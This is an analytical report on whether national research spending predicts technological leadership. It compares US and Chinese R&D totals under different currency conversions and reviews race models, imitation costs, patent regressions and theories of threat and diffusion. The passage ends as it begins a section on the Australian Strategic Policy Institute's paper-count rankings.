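# Does national spending predict leadership at the frontier of a strategic technology?

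## What national spending and technological leadership mean

Research and development spending is the money that governments, firms and universities spend on creating new knowledge and products. Statistical offices total it for each country every year. Governments often treat a rival's larger total as a warning that they will lose the lead in a strategic technology, one they believe will shape military or economic power. The comparison between the United States and China now draws the most attention. In 2024 China spent more than the United States for the first time, about $1.03 trillion compared with about $1.01 trillion.

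Those figures use data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, and OECD (2026) put China's total at 102% of the American one. Advocates of research funding in Washington responded immediately. Hourihan, in *It's Official*, a post for the Association of American Universities, called the change "another stark indicator" of China's rise. Ostertag (2026), in *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment*, urged Congress to reject proposed research cuts and to triple two tax credits. Half a year earlier, *China's R&D spending reports steady growth in 2024* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave the total for the same year as about $506 billion and cited a government statistician who ranked China second in the world. Both accounts use the same yuan total, but their dollar totals differ by half because they use different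 exchange rates.

### From yuan to dollars

China's official total for 2024 is 3,632.68 billion yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). The simplest conversion uses the market exchange rate, which averaged 7.1217 yuan to the dollar in 2024. This gives about $510 billion, or 51% of the American total of $1,009 billion.

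The OECD prefers to convert currencies at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels. It now estimates that 3.53 yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in the United States. Converting China's spending at that rate gives $1,028 billion and puts China first. Using the OECD's previous benchmark of 4 yuan to the dollar, from 2020, puts China second again.

| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | China's 2024 total | Share of US total |
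|---|---|---|---|
| Latest purchasing power parity | 3.53 | $1,028 billion | 102% |
| 2020 purchasing power parity | 4.00 | $908 billion | 90% |
| Average market rate | 7.12 | $510 billion | 51% |

(The OECD gives 90–95% for the middle row.) The ranking reverses at 3.60 yuan to the dollar, only 2% from the rate at which China ranked ahead.

The right conversion rate depends on what the money buys. A Chinese laboratory pays its technicians and builders at Chinese prices, so purchasing power parity is the better rate for that spending. An imported microscope costs roughly the same number of dollars everywhere, so the market rate is better for equipment of that kind. Wages matter a good deal here. The Chinese statisticians report spending of 480,000 yuan per full-time research worker, which implies about 7.6 million person-years of work in 2024. At the market rate, each person-year cost about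 $67,000, including equipment, and a comparison in market dollars makes that effort look small.

In *The polarization of global R&D spending*, Batson (2023) argues for using market exchange rates. He says research money goes mainly on highly skilled staff and specialised equipment, which probably trade in a global market, whereas statisticians designed purchasing power parities to compare the living standards of ordinary people. The argument has some support because research in developing countries clusters in the most advanced cities, where costs are well above the national average (National Science Board, *Comparing International R&D Expenditures*, 2018). But a senior engineer in Shenzhen may still earn less than one in California, so the fair rate for research probably lies between the purchasing power rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar and the market rate of 7.1.

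Nobody publishes an official currency conversion rate for research spending. *International Comparisons of R&D Expenditure*, by Dougherty, Inklaar and colleagues, constructs one for a handful of rich countries, not including China. These rates differ substantially from the general ones and depend mostly on the prices of research labour and materials. Analysts of military budgets face the same problem. A War on the Rocks article on Chinese defence spending recommends a separate rate for each input, such as personnel, operations and equipment.

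A rough version of that method shows how small China's lead is. Let w be the share of China's research budget that goes on things that cost the same everywhere. If that share is converted at the market rate of 7.12 yuan to the dollar and the rest at the purchasing power parity rate of 3.53, the total is 1,028 − 518w billion dollars, which is below the American total once w passes 4%. This somewhat overstates the effect, because the parity rate already reflects the prices of some traded goods, but 4% is a very small share for a budget that includes scientific instruments.

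Revisions can also change the result. Projections from the late 2010s had China passing the United States as early as 2018. In 2020 the OECD revised its conversion rate for China, which pushed the projected crossing years into the future, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Comparison of U.S. and China Gross R&D Investment with PPP Update*. Figures for past years change too. *Cross-National Comparisons of R&D Performance*, from the US government's science statistics centre, NCSES, puts the American lead for 2021 at $138 billion. The next edition, *Global R&D and International Comparisons*, puts it at $121 billion. The difference is nearly as large as China's lead in 2024, which was $19 billion.

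The OECD will not publish R&D spending totals for 2025 until March 2027. China has already announced that it spent more than 3.92 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of national output, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026).

### What the totals count

Businesses provide most of the money for research and development in both countries. They carried out 77% of American research and development in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), and enterprises carried out 77.7% of China's. In 2021, each government paid for about a fifth of its country's total. China's enterprises include state-owned companies, so its government influences more of the spending than the fifth it pays for.

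China and the United States differ much more in the kind of research and development they fund than in how much they spend. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no application in view, applied research seeks knowledge for a set purpose, and experimental development turns existing knowledge into new products and processes. At the purchasing power parity rate that puts China ahead in total spending, China spent about $71 billion on basic research against $145 billion in the United States, and $122 billion on applied research against $180 billion. Its lead comes entirely from development, on which it spent $835 billion against $668 billion. This does not show that either country spends better, since a country trying to catch up might reasonably spend as China does, and a technology close to the market may need development more than basic science.

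The Chinese split is open to question. Cong Cao of the University of Nottingham Ningbo argued in a post on the blog of Hong (2016) that China's statistics understated basic research because they left out the salaries of university staff and the stipends of postdoctoral researchers. That complaint is ten years old and may no longer hold. Doubts about the totals are more recent. For a time, the OECD published no Chinese figures later than 2018, as the news service Science|Business reported in *Puzzle stumps statisticians*.

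Annual totals are also a poor measure of what a country already knows. Yearly NCSES figures show that the United States spent $10.9 trillion on research and development between 2000 and 2022, and China spent $6.7 trillion, or 61% as much. But by 2022, China's annual spending had reached 88% of the American level. Old knowledge loses value, so economists often estimate a stock of knowledge K from each year's spending R with the formula K(this year) = (1 − d) × K(last year) + R(this year), where d is the share that becomes obsolete each year. If d is 15%, a common assumption, and both stocks start from zero in 2000, China's stock in 2022 is 78% of the American one. These figures ignore inflation, and a different d would change the stock estimate. Under any plausible d, though, a country that catches up in annual spending would still need years to catch up in accumulated research.

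The totals exclude most capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets such as factories and data centres, and count only capital bought for research. The OECD's version of the American total includes this research capital and leaves out depreciation, as NCSES explains, which helps to raise the figure from the $993 billion that the United States reports at home to $1,009 billion. Much of the money now going into AI is not counted because it pays for chip factories and data centres that serve customers rather than research.

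A national total also does not show how much goes to any one technology. American businesses spent $302 billion on software research in 2023, $136 billion on biotechnology research, and much of the rest on cars, chemicals and aircraft. Finally, comparing the totals of two countries leaves out allies whose firms may supply the decisive component. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated from 2018 data that the United States and six like-minded countries together accounted for more than half of the world's research and development, compared with about 26% for China.

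### What it means to lead

A country leads in a technology when it holds the frontier, which is the best performance anyone has reached at a given time. The measure of performance has to fit the technology, such as payload for a rocket or transistor density for a chip. Some technologies have several reasonable measures, so one country can lead on speed while another leads on cost. A claim of leadership therefore needs to include the measure used.

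A country either leads or it doesn't, and the lag measures how far ahead the leader is. The lag is the time a follower needs to match what the leader could already do. If the follower's best machine today equals the leader's best machine of eighteen months ago, the lag is eighteen months. A country can lead by two months or by ten years, but it can expect to keep its position through a bad year only with the longer lead.

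Commentators often use other measures in place of the frontier, such as the volume of research. Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending* uses counts of papers and patents as evidence that China is quickly taking the lead in global science and technology. These counts measure how much research a country does, but a thousand competent papers may not improve on the best existing performance.

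A large market share does not necessarily mean technological leadership. According to the National Science Board, China accounted for 30% of the world's semiconductor production by value added in 2024, ahead of Taiwan with 23% and the United States with 19%. But Taiwanese factories make the most advanced chips, and China's share includes many ordinary ones. Profits from a large market share can still pay for the development of better technology.

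Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, can lag far behind the frontier. Between 2020 and 2022, when American laboratories were among the most advanced in AI, business use of AI in production was 4% across the American economy and 26% in the software industry. A country may gain more wealth from wide use than from being first. This affects how much leadership is worth, which is a separate question from who leads.

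### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that spending predicts leadership can mean at least three things, and a formula helps distinguish them. Suppose a country's performance in a technology is A = E × R^β. Here R is its research spending on that technology, β measures how strongly performance responds to spending, and E is everything else that affects performance, including accumulated knowledge, skilled people, institutions, suppliers and ideas from abroad.

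In its weakest sense, the claim is that countries with a high R tend to have a high A. This could be true even if β were zero, because countries with good universities and stable governments may both spend more on research and invent more.

A stronger, causal claim is that extra spending leads a country to make more progress than it otherwise would have. In the formula, this means β is greater than zero. This is the claim that matters to a finance ministry deciding whether research is worth funding. It does not compare the country with its rivals, so a country can earn an excellent return on its research and remain in second place.

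People who talk about a spending gap usually assume that the bigger spender of two rivals will lead in a given technology. For countries 1 and 2, the formula gives A₁/A₂ = (E₁/E₂) × (R₁/R₂)^β, so the assumption holds only when the advantage in spending outweighs any disadvantage in everything else. If β is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, a country that spends twice as much gains about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07), and it still trails if its rival's E is 8% higher. China's 2% spending lead over the United States in 2024 would give it a technological advantage of about 0.2% if both countries gave the technology the same share of their budgets. At the market exchange rate, the same calculation gives the United States a 7% advantage.

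This report asks whether spending can forecast which rival will lead, but most of the available evidence concerns averages and the causal claim. Economists have data on dozens of countries and thousands of firms, but there have been few contests between two great powers over one technology. Forecasting from a causal return requires assuming that the rivals are otherwise alike, that the money reaches the technology in question, and that spillovers, the benefits of one party's research to others who did not pay for it, are small. The forecast must also be more accurate than simple alternatives. A coin toss would be right in half of all two-sided contests, and predicting that the current leader will still lead in five years may be much more accurate than that.

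### The kinds of evidence

Formal models of technology races show under what conditions the bigger spender would win. They can show which facts matter, such as how quickly a follower can copy the leader, but not what those facts are. Comparisons across countries measure the average relationship between spending and results, and researchers can use them to test whether it holds after controlling for wealth and institutions.

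Natural experiments give the best estimates of the effects of extra money or extra scientists. These are events outside the researchers' control, such as a sudden rise in a defence budget, that change one factor for some groups and not others. They are less useful for questions about national spending because the group that gains is usually a firm, an industry or a region rather than a country.

Past rivalries in weapons, space, computers and chips directly test whether spending predicts leadership, since each had two sides, two budgets and a result. There are few of them, and secrecy makes some of the budgets uncertain. China's industrial programmes allow a comparison within one country. The state backed many industries but only some reached the frontier, and total national spending cannot explain the difference. Of these cases, governments now care most about AI, where budgets, the frontier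 and the lag behind it can be tracked almost month by month, though the contest is not finished.

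## What models of technology races say about money

Around 1980, economists began publishing mathematical models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with an invention. Political scientists later adapted these models to weapons. All such models need an assumption about how much progress extra money buys.

### Diminishing returns

Doubling a laboratory's budget rarely doubles its discoveries, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are already doing and some steps cannot start until earlier ones finish. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. They usually model the new knowledge that a country or firm produces in a year as proportional to R^p, where R is its research spending and p is less than one. If p is 0.5, quadrupling spending doubles the new knowledge produced.

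Most estimates of p are lower than that. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates several, many from American patent data. Kortum's two studies from the early 1990s put p between 0.12 and 0.3, and Hall and co-authors got 0.16 to 0.34 in 1988. The highest estimate in the table is 0.56, from Pakes and Griliches in 1984.

In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled the published estimates of the elasticity of research output with respect to spending and found an average of around 0.2. At that value, doubling research spending adds about 15% to output, and doubling output takes 32 times the spending. They also found some evidence of publication bias, where journals prefer certain results, so the true average may differ. Estimates tend to be higher when economists count research workers instead of money, and lower when the sample includes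 only rich countries.

These numbers are uncertain, partly because research is hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, describes the difficulty of choosing measures of research inputs and outputs. Economists commonly measure output by patents or economy-wide productivity, and neither tracks the frontier of one technology. The estimates also describe ordinary budgets. A technology that needs one very expensive machine may yield nothing until spending covers the machine's price, so returns increase over that range.

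The power p describes the effect of raising spending within a given year, but research can also become less productive over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that across industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while its productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work alongside other evidence that mostly points the same way, and the blog Nintil describes a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States.

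A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why Bloom and co-authors count progress as steady when a technology improves by the same percentage every year. The objection matters for theories of economic growth but much less for a race, because both rivals face the same difficulty however progress is measured.

One equation captures both effects. A country with technology level A adds R^p × A^φ of new knowledge each year, where R is its spending and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. Suppose one country always spends s times as much as another, and both budgets grow at the same steady rate. If neither shares its discoveries and φ is below one, the ratio of their technology levels settles at s^(p/(1−φ)). If each can use everything the other discovers, the ratio is only s^p. With p = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, a country that spends four times as much ends up 1.74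 times as advanced without sharing and 1.32 times as advanced with it. So the β in the formula A = E × R^β depends partly on how freely knowledge crosses borders.

The predicted lead also depends heavily on φ. If φ is raised to 0.8, a country with closed borders that spends four times as much as its rival ends up four times as advanced. Published estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* range from 0.1 to 1.44, and at any value above one, a lead grows without limit when borders are closed. These estimates vary too much to calculate a reliable national advantage.

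### The chance of coming first

The simplest race model concerns a single breakthrough. Each side's chance of achieving it in a given year is proportional to its spending raised to the power p. If the American chance were 20% a year and the Chinese chance 10%, then a breakthrough, whenever it came, would be twice as likely to be American, so the United States would come first with probability 20/(20 + 10), or 67%. (Strictly, these are continuous rates, so a breakthrough can come at any moment.) In general, a side that spends s times as much as its rival has odds of s^p to 1 of coming first, or a probability of s^p / (s^p + 1).

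| Power p | Spends 4 times as much | Spends 23 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 96% |

The bigger spender is always more likely to win, but at the average estimate of p, a country outspent 23 to 1 still has about a one-in-three chance. To be 90% sure of winning, a country would need to spend 9 times as much as its rival if p were 1, 81 times as much if p were 0.5, and about 59,000 times as much if p were 0.2.

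The 2024 gap between American and Chinese research spending looks small on this scale. At purchasing power parity, China spent 2% more, which gives it a 50.2% chance of coming first when p is 0.5. At the market exchange rate, the United States spent about twice as much as China, which gives it a 58% chance. Both figures assume that each country spends the same share of its research budget on the technology.

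Differences in skill can easily outweigh money. If one side gets twice as much out of any given budget, then with p at 0.5 it has an even chance against a rival with four times the money. With p at 0.2, a 32% edge in skill is enough to match that rival. But most strategic technologies need a series of advances, and a small advantage at each step adds up. A country with a 67% chance of making each breakthrough first has a 79% chance of being the first to make three.

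The model leaves out past work, so a country that has worked on a technology for twenty years has the same chance this year as a newcomer with the same budget. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is hardly a race, since nobody can pull ahead. For technologies in which knowledge builds up over decades, the time a follower needs to catch up is a better guide.

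### From a spending gap to a lag

The lag follows from r, the ratio of the leader's effective input to the follower's, and G, the factor by which effective input grows each year. Effective input is research spending adjusted for what each dollar buys, so it grows when budgets grow and when tools get better or cheaper.

If the leader's input is X today, it was X/G a year ago and X/G^L when we go back L years. The follower's input today is X/r. It is therefore where the leader was when G^L = r, and solving for L gives

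L = ln r / ln G.

The same spending gap can mean a short or long lag, depending on how fast inputs grow. If the leader has seven times the follower's input, the follower trails by about 10 months when inputs grow tenfold a year, and by about 11 years when they grow by 20% a year.

The power p does not appear in the formula because diminishing returns shrink the follower's disadvantage in performance and slow the leader's progress by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel when the gap is measured in time. A short lag can therefore come with a large difference in performance. With p at 0.5, the leader's technology is 2.6 times as good as the follower's in both examples, and that difference may matter more than the lag to an army that has to fight next month.

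The formula assumes the two sides are equally skilled. If the follower instead gets half as much from each unit of input as the leader, its effective disadvantage is 14 to 1, and it trails by about 14 months in the fast-growing field and 14 years in the slow one.

It also assumes that the ratio between the two inputs is constant and has been for some time. If the leader's input grows by 20% a year and the follower's by 50%, the sevenfold gap closes in ln 7 / ln 1.25, or a little under nine years. At that point the follower's input matches the leader's, but the follower may still have less accumulated knowledge.

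When growth in inputs slows, the follower's lag lengthens even if each side's share of the total stays the same. Suppose inputs in a fast-growing field go from growing tenfold a year to growing 20% a year, while the leader still has seven times as much as the follower. The lag would gradually lengthen from 10 months to nearly 11 years. Conversely, when growth speeds up, the lag shrinks and followers appear to catch up, even if they are no closer in resources. Comparing the formula with measured lags, such as those between American and Chinese AI models, therefore requires knowing how quickly inputs are growing as well as who has more of them.

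### What copying costs

The formula's least realistic assumption is that the follower has to discover everything for itself. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his co-workers made the first systematic measurements of what imitation costs. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes their data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the north-eastern United States. A rival had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated the cost of imitating the other 14. The costs covered everything from applied research to building the plant and starting to market the product.

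On average, legal imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, falling below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's know-how, the detailed technical experience that patents do not disclose and outsiders cannot easily get.

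Patents gave little protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the patented successful products within four years, and the firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The estimated increase was about 30% for prescription drugs but 7% for electronics and machinery.

A later survey by Levin and co-authors found somewhat higher copying costs. In 86% of the industries covered, duplicating a major unpatented product cost more than half as much as the original research. Scherer, who cites that result, adds that the imitator of a new airliner may have to spend as much money and time as the first maker. All this evidence comes from commercial products that a rival could buy and take apart. A government can make a weapon harder to copy by keeping it secret, although spies can make copying easier again.

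If copying costs a fraction c of what inventing costs, the follower's effective disadvantage in the lag formula falls from r to c × r. With r = 7 and Mansfield's average of c = 0.65, the lag falls from 10 months to about 8 in the fast-growing field, and from nearly 11 years to about 8 in the slow one. The gain is modest, though cheaper copying would close more of the gap. Copying alone cannot put the follower in front, because the leader must first make something to copy. If an imitator waits for a product that took five years to develop and then needs 70% of that time to copy it, it will be three and a half years behind.

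General knowledge can spread even when no one tries to copy a product. If both sides can use all of each other's discoveries, the equation with φ gives a lag of (1 − φ) × ln r / ln G, which at φ = 0.5 is half as long as without sharing. The leader stays ahead, but its spending also funds part of the follower's progress. Economists since Kenneth Arrow have worried that cheap imitation leaves firms with little reason to innovate. Mansfield found that firms introduced new products anyway, mostly because they expected to profit before imitators arrived.

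### Spending as a response to the gap

In the models so far, budgets are fixed in advance. Real rivals adjust their spending in response to each other during the race, which makes it much harder to infer anything from a correlation between spending and success.

Fudenberg and co-authors built an extreme example in which two firms compete for one patent. Each firm's chance of success in any month depends on how long it has been doing the research. Early research loses money, and a firm recovers the loss only if it stays in long enough for its chances to improve. A firm alone in the race would expect a profit, but if both firms kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss, because a rival makes it more likely that the race will end before a firm's chances improve.

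If one firm starts a day early and both continue, the early starter will be the first to gain enough experience that staying in pays even against a competitor. From then on it will never quit, and the late starter would only lose money by carrying on. The late starter can foresee this, so it drops out at once. This is called ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small head start. In data from many such races, the bigger spender would always win, even though the head start decided both the spending and the winner.

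The result depends on the follower having no way to jump ahead. The same paper shows that the follower may stay in the race if the research has two stages and a lucky discovery in the first can put it ahead. Secrecy can also prolong the race, because if firms see each other's efforts only after a delay, the follower may be able to catch up before the leader reacts. As the delay shrinks to zero, the leader's early start becomes decisive again.

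In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. The winner depends on factors such as how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A side that values the prize more will usually also spend more, so high spending may simply be a sign of how much a country wants to win.

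Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck to the model. In their version, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race.

Political scientist Vally Koubi applied this approach to states in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), and found that countries put most into developing a weapon when they are level, and that the leader outspends the laggard. A laggard state may still have reason to spend heavily because, unlike a firm in a market, it cannot easily leave a dangerous neighbourhood. Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) reports that in the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but about 80% of its military research.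 It also reports that American military research spending doubled in real terms between 1981 and 1987, while the defence budget as a whole grew by 38%. These figures fit the idea that close rivals compete hardest through research, although the two richest military powers might have dominated research in any case.

States can also respond to a rival by accepting more danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this response in a race where more safety means less performance.

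Laboratory experiments give the theory mixed support. In *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo 2002), people played the 1987 Harris and Vickers game. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie 2025) tested a version of the Fudenberg game in which players choose no, low or high effort in each round, and both gain a bonus when both invest. The results came closer to the theory, with effort highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

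In the equilibrium of that game, tied players should both choose high effort, but a player with a lead of two points or more should choose low effort, because the rival has given up. High effort costs more than three times as much as low effort, so a leader that far ahead should spend less than a third of what it would spend in a tie.

There is also some evidence from real firms. *Does Winning A Patent Race Lead To More Follow-On Innovation?* (2017) uses regression discontinuity, which compares winners and losers near the dividing line, where they should be alike in other ways. Winners did significantly more follow-on innovation. Being ahead can thus lead to more research later, and a correlation between research and leadership will include that effect.

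When the laggard spends more, the bias runs the other way, and money seems to matter less than it does. In A = E × R^β, if β is 0.5 and a country's E is 20% below its rival's because its universities are weaker, it can match its rival's technology by spending 56% more. An observer who saw one country spending far more for equal technology might conclude that money has no effect, even though the extra spending is the only reason the countries are level. If the observer instead looked at races in which followers had given up, money would seem to decide everything.

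Checking whether the spending came before the lead helps only a little, because governments also spend in response to gaps they expect. A cleaner test would use a change in spending unrelated to who was ahead.

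## Comparisons across countries and their institutions

Comparisons between countries show how closely research spending and results go together, and how much results can differ between countries with similar budgets. They cannot cleanly test whether spending causes the results, because no country sets its research budget at random. Most of these studies measure results by counting patents.

### How much spending explains

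The best-known study covers 17 rich countries from 1973 to 1995. *Understanding the Drivers of National Innovative Capacity* (Furman, Porter and Stern, 2000) summarises it, and the full version appeared in 2002. The study counts "international patents", which for most countries means inventions patented both at home and in the United States. Patenting abroad is expensive, so firms rarely do it for trivial inventions. The study then relates each country's patents to its characteristics three years earlier.

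In the full version, research spending alone accounts for 89% of the variation in patents, but the number of researchers also accounts for 89%, and population accounts for nearly as much as national output does.

| Single measure | Share of variation in patents |
|---|---|
| Population | 68% |
| National output | 81% |
| Research and development spending | 89% |
| Number of scientists and engineers | 89% |

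Much of the 89% therefore reflects the fact that large countries have more of everything. The remaining 11% can also include big differences between similar countries. For example, if patent counts typically differed from the average by a factor of five, an unexplained 11% would leave a typical error of a factor of 1.7 for each country, and two countries with identical budgets would typically differ by a factor of about two.

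A country's wealth, education spending, patent protection, openness to trade, and way of funding and organising research together account for nearly half of the variation between countries that research spending and the number of researchers leave unexplained. When wealth is also controlled for, the other measures still account for more than a quarter of the remaining variation.

In the regression Furman and colleagues prefer, which holds the other factors constant, 10% more research spending goes with about 2.6% more patents, 10% more researchers with 8.8% more, and one more point on a ten-point scale of patent protection with 22% more. When they added each country's accumulated patents to the regression, the figure for spending fell to about 0.5%. This suggests that a country's patent record is a better guide to next year's patents than its latest research budget. It does not show that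 spending has no effect, because past patents partly reflect past spending.

A 10% increase in both money and researchers is associated with about 11.6% more patents. This is far larger than the average estimate in the previous section, where 10% more spending adds about 2% to research output. One likely reason is that a country with twice as many researchers can work on twice as many problems, which raises its total patent count without making any single technology twice as good. Some of the relationship may also arise because good results lead countries to spend more.

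The study is also poorly suited to explaining why the United States leads. It counts American patents differently, because the American patent office is the home office for American inventors, and corrects for this with a separate constant for the United States. That constant also absorbs any other lasting difference between the United States and the other countries.

Furman and Hayes (2004), in *Catching up or standing still?*, extended the work to 23 countries between 1978 and 1999. Comparing across countries and over time, they found that 10% more spending went with 5.4% more patents. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the figure fell to 2.1%. More than half of the apparent effect of money came from lasting differences between countries, but the effect of employing more researchers persisted.

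They also sorted the countries into groups. Britain, France, Canada and five others had policies much like those of the leaders (Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States), but they invested far less per person and stayed behind. Japan increased its research staff by about 85% over the period and France by 32%. The authors concluded that leadership requires both good policies and rising investment. This overstates the evidence a little, because they grouped countries by the number of patents that their regression predicted. That prediction already includes investment, so the groups were bound to differ in investment to some extent.

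### Threats from abroad and conflict at home

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation* (2016) examines why some countries build institutions and spend money to support innovation. In a talk on the same research, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018), Taylor argues that none of the usual explanations, including democracy, free markets, patent systems and research subsidies, is necessary or sufficient for becoming a top innovator. By 2014, twenty countries had been strong democracies for at least thirty years without becoming top innovators, among them India, Spain, Australia and Norway. Japan reached the top group with heavy government control of trade and investment, and the United States did so with strong antitrust law and many small firms.

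Taylor's own explanation starts with the people who lose when technology changes, such as workers with outdated skills and firms with outdated factories. Georgia Tech, Taylor's university, quotes Taylor as saying that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". A government will usually give in to them unless it fears foreign threats more than trouble at home, a condition Taylor calls creative insecurity. The foreign threat can be military, which gives a government reason to develop its own weapons, or economic, as when a country must earn foreign currency to pay for imported food and fuel. Taylor weighs signs of these threats against strikes, inequality and recent civil war.

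Institutions still matter in this account, but as tools that insecure governments have a reason to use. Foreign contacts matter too, because students who train abroad, foreign consultants and foreign-owned factories all bring in the kind of know-how that Mansfield found was hard to copy.

Between 1975 and 1995, countries involved in more serious international conflicts tended to innovate more, but the relationship was weak. None of the correlations Taylor plots is above 0.35, so no single level of conflict explains more than about 12% of the variation.

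In the late 1970s, a group of emerging Asian countries and a group of Latin American ones received similar numbers of American patents, but by the late 1990s the Asian countries were far ahead, according to Furman and Hayes. Taylor's theory would predict such a gap between South Korea and Mexico, because South Korea had a hostile neighbour and almost no oil, while Mexico had oil and no serious fear of invasion. Research spending would predict the same result. Mexico spent less than $100 per person on research in 1999, and industry paid for under 30% of it, compared with about 70% in South Korea. The threat may explain why South Korea decided to spend.

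Ireland and Britain are harder to explain. From the early 1980s, Ireland's research staff grew nearly tenfold and its American patents rose by 350%, while Britain's research spending and patents each rose by about 30%. If military threat alone drove innovation, Britain should have done better, because it was a nuclear-armed member of NATO that fought a war in 1982, while Ireland was neutral. Taylor's theory can still fit if Ireland's insecurity was economic, but it is difficult to refute if its supporters can choose which kind of threat counts after seeing the result. Pakistan raises a similar problem, because it has fought several wars with India without becoming a leading innovator. A supporter of the theory would point to Pakistan's domestic conflicts, and a sceptic would want external threats and domestic conflicts measured before anyone looks at the patents.

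If threats lead governments both to spend more and to adopt better policies, a regression that leaves out threats will overstate the effect of spending. The same problem arises in the race models, where the contest itself determines the budgets.

*Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) is the largest statistical study of threats and technology. It examines adoption, meaning the use of a technology regardless of where it was invented, and covers twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states, which they expected to make each state less secure.

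They measured the concentration of power with each state's share, s, of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel output, and energy use. With n states in the world, concentration is

√[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The concentration index equals 1 if one state holds everything and 0 if all states hold equal shares. Over the two centuries it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. When concentration was 0.04 below average, the use of new technologies per person grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.3%. In yearly world averages, concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation in the pace of adoption. In the detailed data on each technology in each country, the whole model accounts for only 9% of the variation.

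Sweden shows how a military threat could lead a country to spend more on a strategic technology. Its parliament had rejected public money for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Supporters then compared railways to fortifications and won the argument, and by the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

This is not evidence about who leads, for two reasons. The concentration of power is the same for every country in a given year, so it can explain why the whole world speeds up but not why one country overtakes another, which Milner and Solstad do not try to explain. They also found no link between concentration and when people invented the twenty technologies. Their regressions do not include research spending, so they cannot show how its effect compares with that of rivalry. The result also rests on a few large shifts in power,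 although it held when they tried many other measures and samples.

### Diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose to the top by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across many industries. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) contrasts this with the older "leading sectors" theory, in which a country gains power by dominating a few new industries before anyone else.

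If one country invents a machine that raises a worker's output by 50%, but only a tenth of its workers use it, the country's output rises by 5%. A rival that copies the machine five years later and gives it to 40% of its workers gains 20%. To do that, the rival needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the machine to each industry. Most of the cost of training them falls outside research and development totals, so a comparison of research budgets would miss much of the rival's advantage.

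Ding's main example is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Britain had industrialised first, and Germany led in chemistry, where its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States overtook both in economic output. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and common standards for parts made the methods easier to transfer. Germany's scientists were better than America's at the time, but Ding thinks America's broad base of engineers mattered more.

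This history is about national power, which a country can gain without holding the frontier. German firms still led the world in dyes in 1914, when the American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's. A government that fears a rival's better missile or chip gets little comfort from having more productive factories. The United States also had more people, more land and a larger home market than either rival, which would have made it the largest economy even with average diffusion.

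Diffusion can help a country reach the frontier later, because wide use brings in revenue and practical experience, but this route is slow and uncertain. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the United States put computers to wider use than Japan did in the 1980s and its economy benefited more, but Japanese firms still led several electronics industries.

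Ding applies the argument to China as well. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview about the book, he claims that China is much worse at spreading technology than the usual accounts suggest. If so, China will gain less national power from its inventions than its large research budget implies, whether or not the spending helps it lead at the frontier.

### Rankings by papers

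Governments often use counts of research papers to assess individual technologies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank backed by the Australian government, publishes a widely quoted count called the Critical Technology Tracker. It counts how many of the most-cited 10% of papers in each of 74 fields come from each country over five years.

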